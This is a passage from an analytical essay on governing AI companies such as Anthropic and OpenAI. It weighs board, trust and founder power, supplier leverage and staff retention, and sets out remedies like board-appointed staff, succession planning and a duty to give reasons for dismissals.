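Investors would have less influence over the outcome at first, because Anthropic could meet its near-term commitments without new investment. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30. But a long walkout would hurt revenue, and some of Google's promised financing depends on conditions that can include revenue targets.

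The Trust would probably lose if the founders stood by Amodei and the staff followed them, but it would have a better chance if the founders split. A vote would do less damage than a mass resignation, and it would also protect the company from trustees who had made a bad mistake. But the arrangement protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside shareholders than from its own founders and staff, who are best placed to build something dangerous.

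### Remedies for the failures seen so far

The foundation's right to appoint directors, the safety committee's veto and the Trust's special share all strengthen formal authority, which OpenAI's directors already had plenty of in 2023. Most of what went wrong concerned their power in practice, and most remedies for that don't need a new legal structure.

| Failure seen in practice | Remedy | What it strengthens |
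|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directors couldn't agree on how to fill empty seats | A larger independent board and a deadline for filling vacancies | Formal authority |
| OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter | Staff and auditors who report to the board | Effective power |
| Murati worked for Altman's return, and Nvidia had no permanent successor | A successor whom the board has prepared in advance | Effective power |
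| OpenAI's board gave no examples of Altman's lack of candor | A duty to give reasons | Effective power |
| Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to its staff | Cash reserves and several suppliers | Effective power |
| A sale of employees' units seemed to depend on Altman | Payments that don't depend on who is chief executive | Effective power |

A board should be large enough that one resignation doesn't change who controls it. If a seat stays empty for, say, 60 days, the independent directors could be allowed to fill it without the chief executive's vote. Directors on a larger board can't rely on surprise, so they should plan to investigate openly. Anthropic's trustees can already fill their empty seats without the founders' votes, so they mainly need a deadline for doing so.

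**Staff and information.** In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that can judge one major decision in five leaves the chief executive deciding 72% of the time. If the board had a few employees of its own and could judge half of all decisions with their help, the chief executive's share would fall to 45% (0.5 × 0.9). OpenAI's safety committee could hire such people and decide their pay and promotion. The chief executive might resent this and bring fewer proposals, but that risk is worth accepting for decisions on dangerous releases.

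Directors should meet senior executives regularly without the chief executive and agree each year on who would take over in an emergency. They should also ask that person, in general terms, what would make them refuse the job. This takes little effort, and a chief executive has little reason to object, because any company needs a plan in case its leader falls ill.

American securities rules require listed companies to announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to say why the board dismissed them. An AI company's bylaws could require directors to give staff written reasons within two days and show the evidence to an outside lawyer, while still letting them protect their sources. The risk of a defamation suit is a reason to describe incidents rather than make general accusations about character. If the directors wrote the explanation before the vote, they would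 see where their evidence was weak.

Zinner reports that five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale during its listing also sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They have no general voting rights, but their contracts govern deliveries and financing. Zinner adds that this doesn't show any of them has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic. A board could ask suppliers to promise normal service for several months after any change of chief executive. Asking them not to hire the company's staff is riskier, because competition law restricts such agreements and California protects employees' freedom to change jobs.

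A company could promise in advance to pay employees who stay for six months after a change of leadership. In the invented example of the staff letter, an employee gained by signing once half of their colleagues had signed. If employees had expected an extra $300,000 for staying under a new chief executive, that threshold would have been about 68%, slightly above the 66% who had signed in the first published count. Paying all 770 employees would have cost $231 million, a small sum for a company worth $86 billion. Some staff would have called the payment a bribe, and it would not have swayed people who signed out of anger or loyalty.

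Overseers' equity needs limits as well. Nvidia's longest-serving directors had fortunes in its shares when they reversed their decision, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's foundation can't easily give up its stake, which pays for its charitable work, but it could gradually sell part of it and reinvest the money elsewhere. It would then lose less if OpenAI's value fell. Under the agreement with California, its right to appoint the company's directors isn't based on how many shares it owns.
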